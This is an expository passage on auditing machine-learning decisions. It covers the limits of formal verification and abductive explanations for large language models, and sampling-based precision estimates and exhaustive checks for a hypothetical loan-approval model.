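Entailment checks are far from scaling to large language models. In 2026, Marques-Silva reported seeing no progress since 2019 in computing unrestricted abductive explanations for neural networks. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), which covers a related kind of formal explanation, used networks with hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons.

Verifiers that check only a neighbourhood can handle larger networks. The 2026 competition included an image network with 138 million parameters, though some of its tests allowed only one pixel to change. The only text model was a sentence classifier with about 4,000 parameters, which takes 30 numbers as input. The competition also included two vision transformers, which share the basic design of language models. Their creators had cut them to two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters because transformers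 are hard to verify. Llama 3 8B, the language model that Yu, Liu and Zhang explained with Anchors, is about 100,000 times larger than the bigger of these two transformers, and it is small by current standards.

An auditor can roughly estimate precision by sampling, because a few hundred runs are enough however large the model is. Suppose a lender has a language model read application letters and answer "approve" or "reject". An auditor can keep the sentence about income, replace the rest with passages from other letters, and count how often the answer stays the same. The result applies only to that way of rewriting letters, so the auditor has to publish the method along with the estimate.

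Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt. If r stands for the random choices the model makes while writing its answer, and y is the answer being explained, precision becomes

$$\Pr_{z \sim D,\; r}\left[\, f(z, r) = y \mid z_S = x_S \,\right]$$

If the model approves the same letter only nine times out of ten, even the full letter doesn't guarantee approval. The auditor should measure this variation before testing changes to the letter, because otherwise they might attribute the model's randomness to those changes. A company may also update its model without warning, so the result holds only for the version tested.

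An auditor can establish a guarantee without exceptions by querying the model on every relevant prompt, if there are few enough of them. A form letter with five levels of income, five of debt, four kinds of employment and two citizenship statuses has 200 versions. Fixing the income leaves 40, and the auditor can run them all. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt and approves all 40, that income entails approval within the form. The guarantee doesn't cover a letter with even one extra sentence.

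A language model's stated reasons for a decision are not evidence that those reasons are sufficient. Casper and colleagues cite research showing that such reasons often don't reflect how the model reached its answer. An auditor can still use them to choose what to test. If the model writes that it approved an applicant because of a high income, the auditor can hold income fixed and measure the precision of that explanation like any other.

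A lender could make its system easier to audit by using the language model only to fill in the four features from the letter and letting the simple classifier make the decision. A solver can prove that "high income and low debt" entails approval by the classifier. Sampling is then needed only to test how well the language model reads letters, and people can check its readings against the letters themselves. If tests show that it reads both features correctly in 98% of letters from people who have a high income and low debt, at least 98% of those people will be approved.
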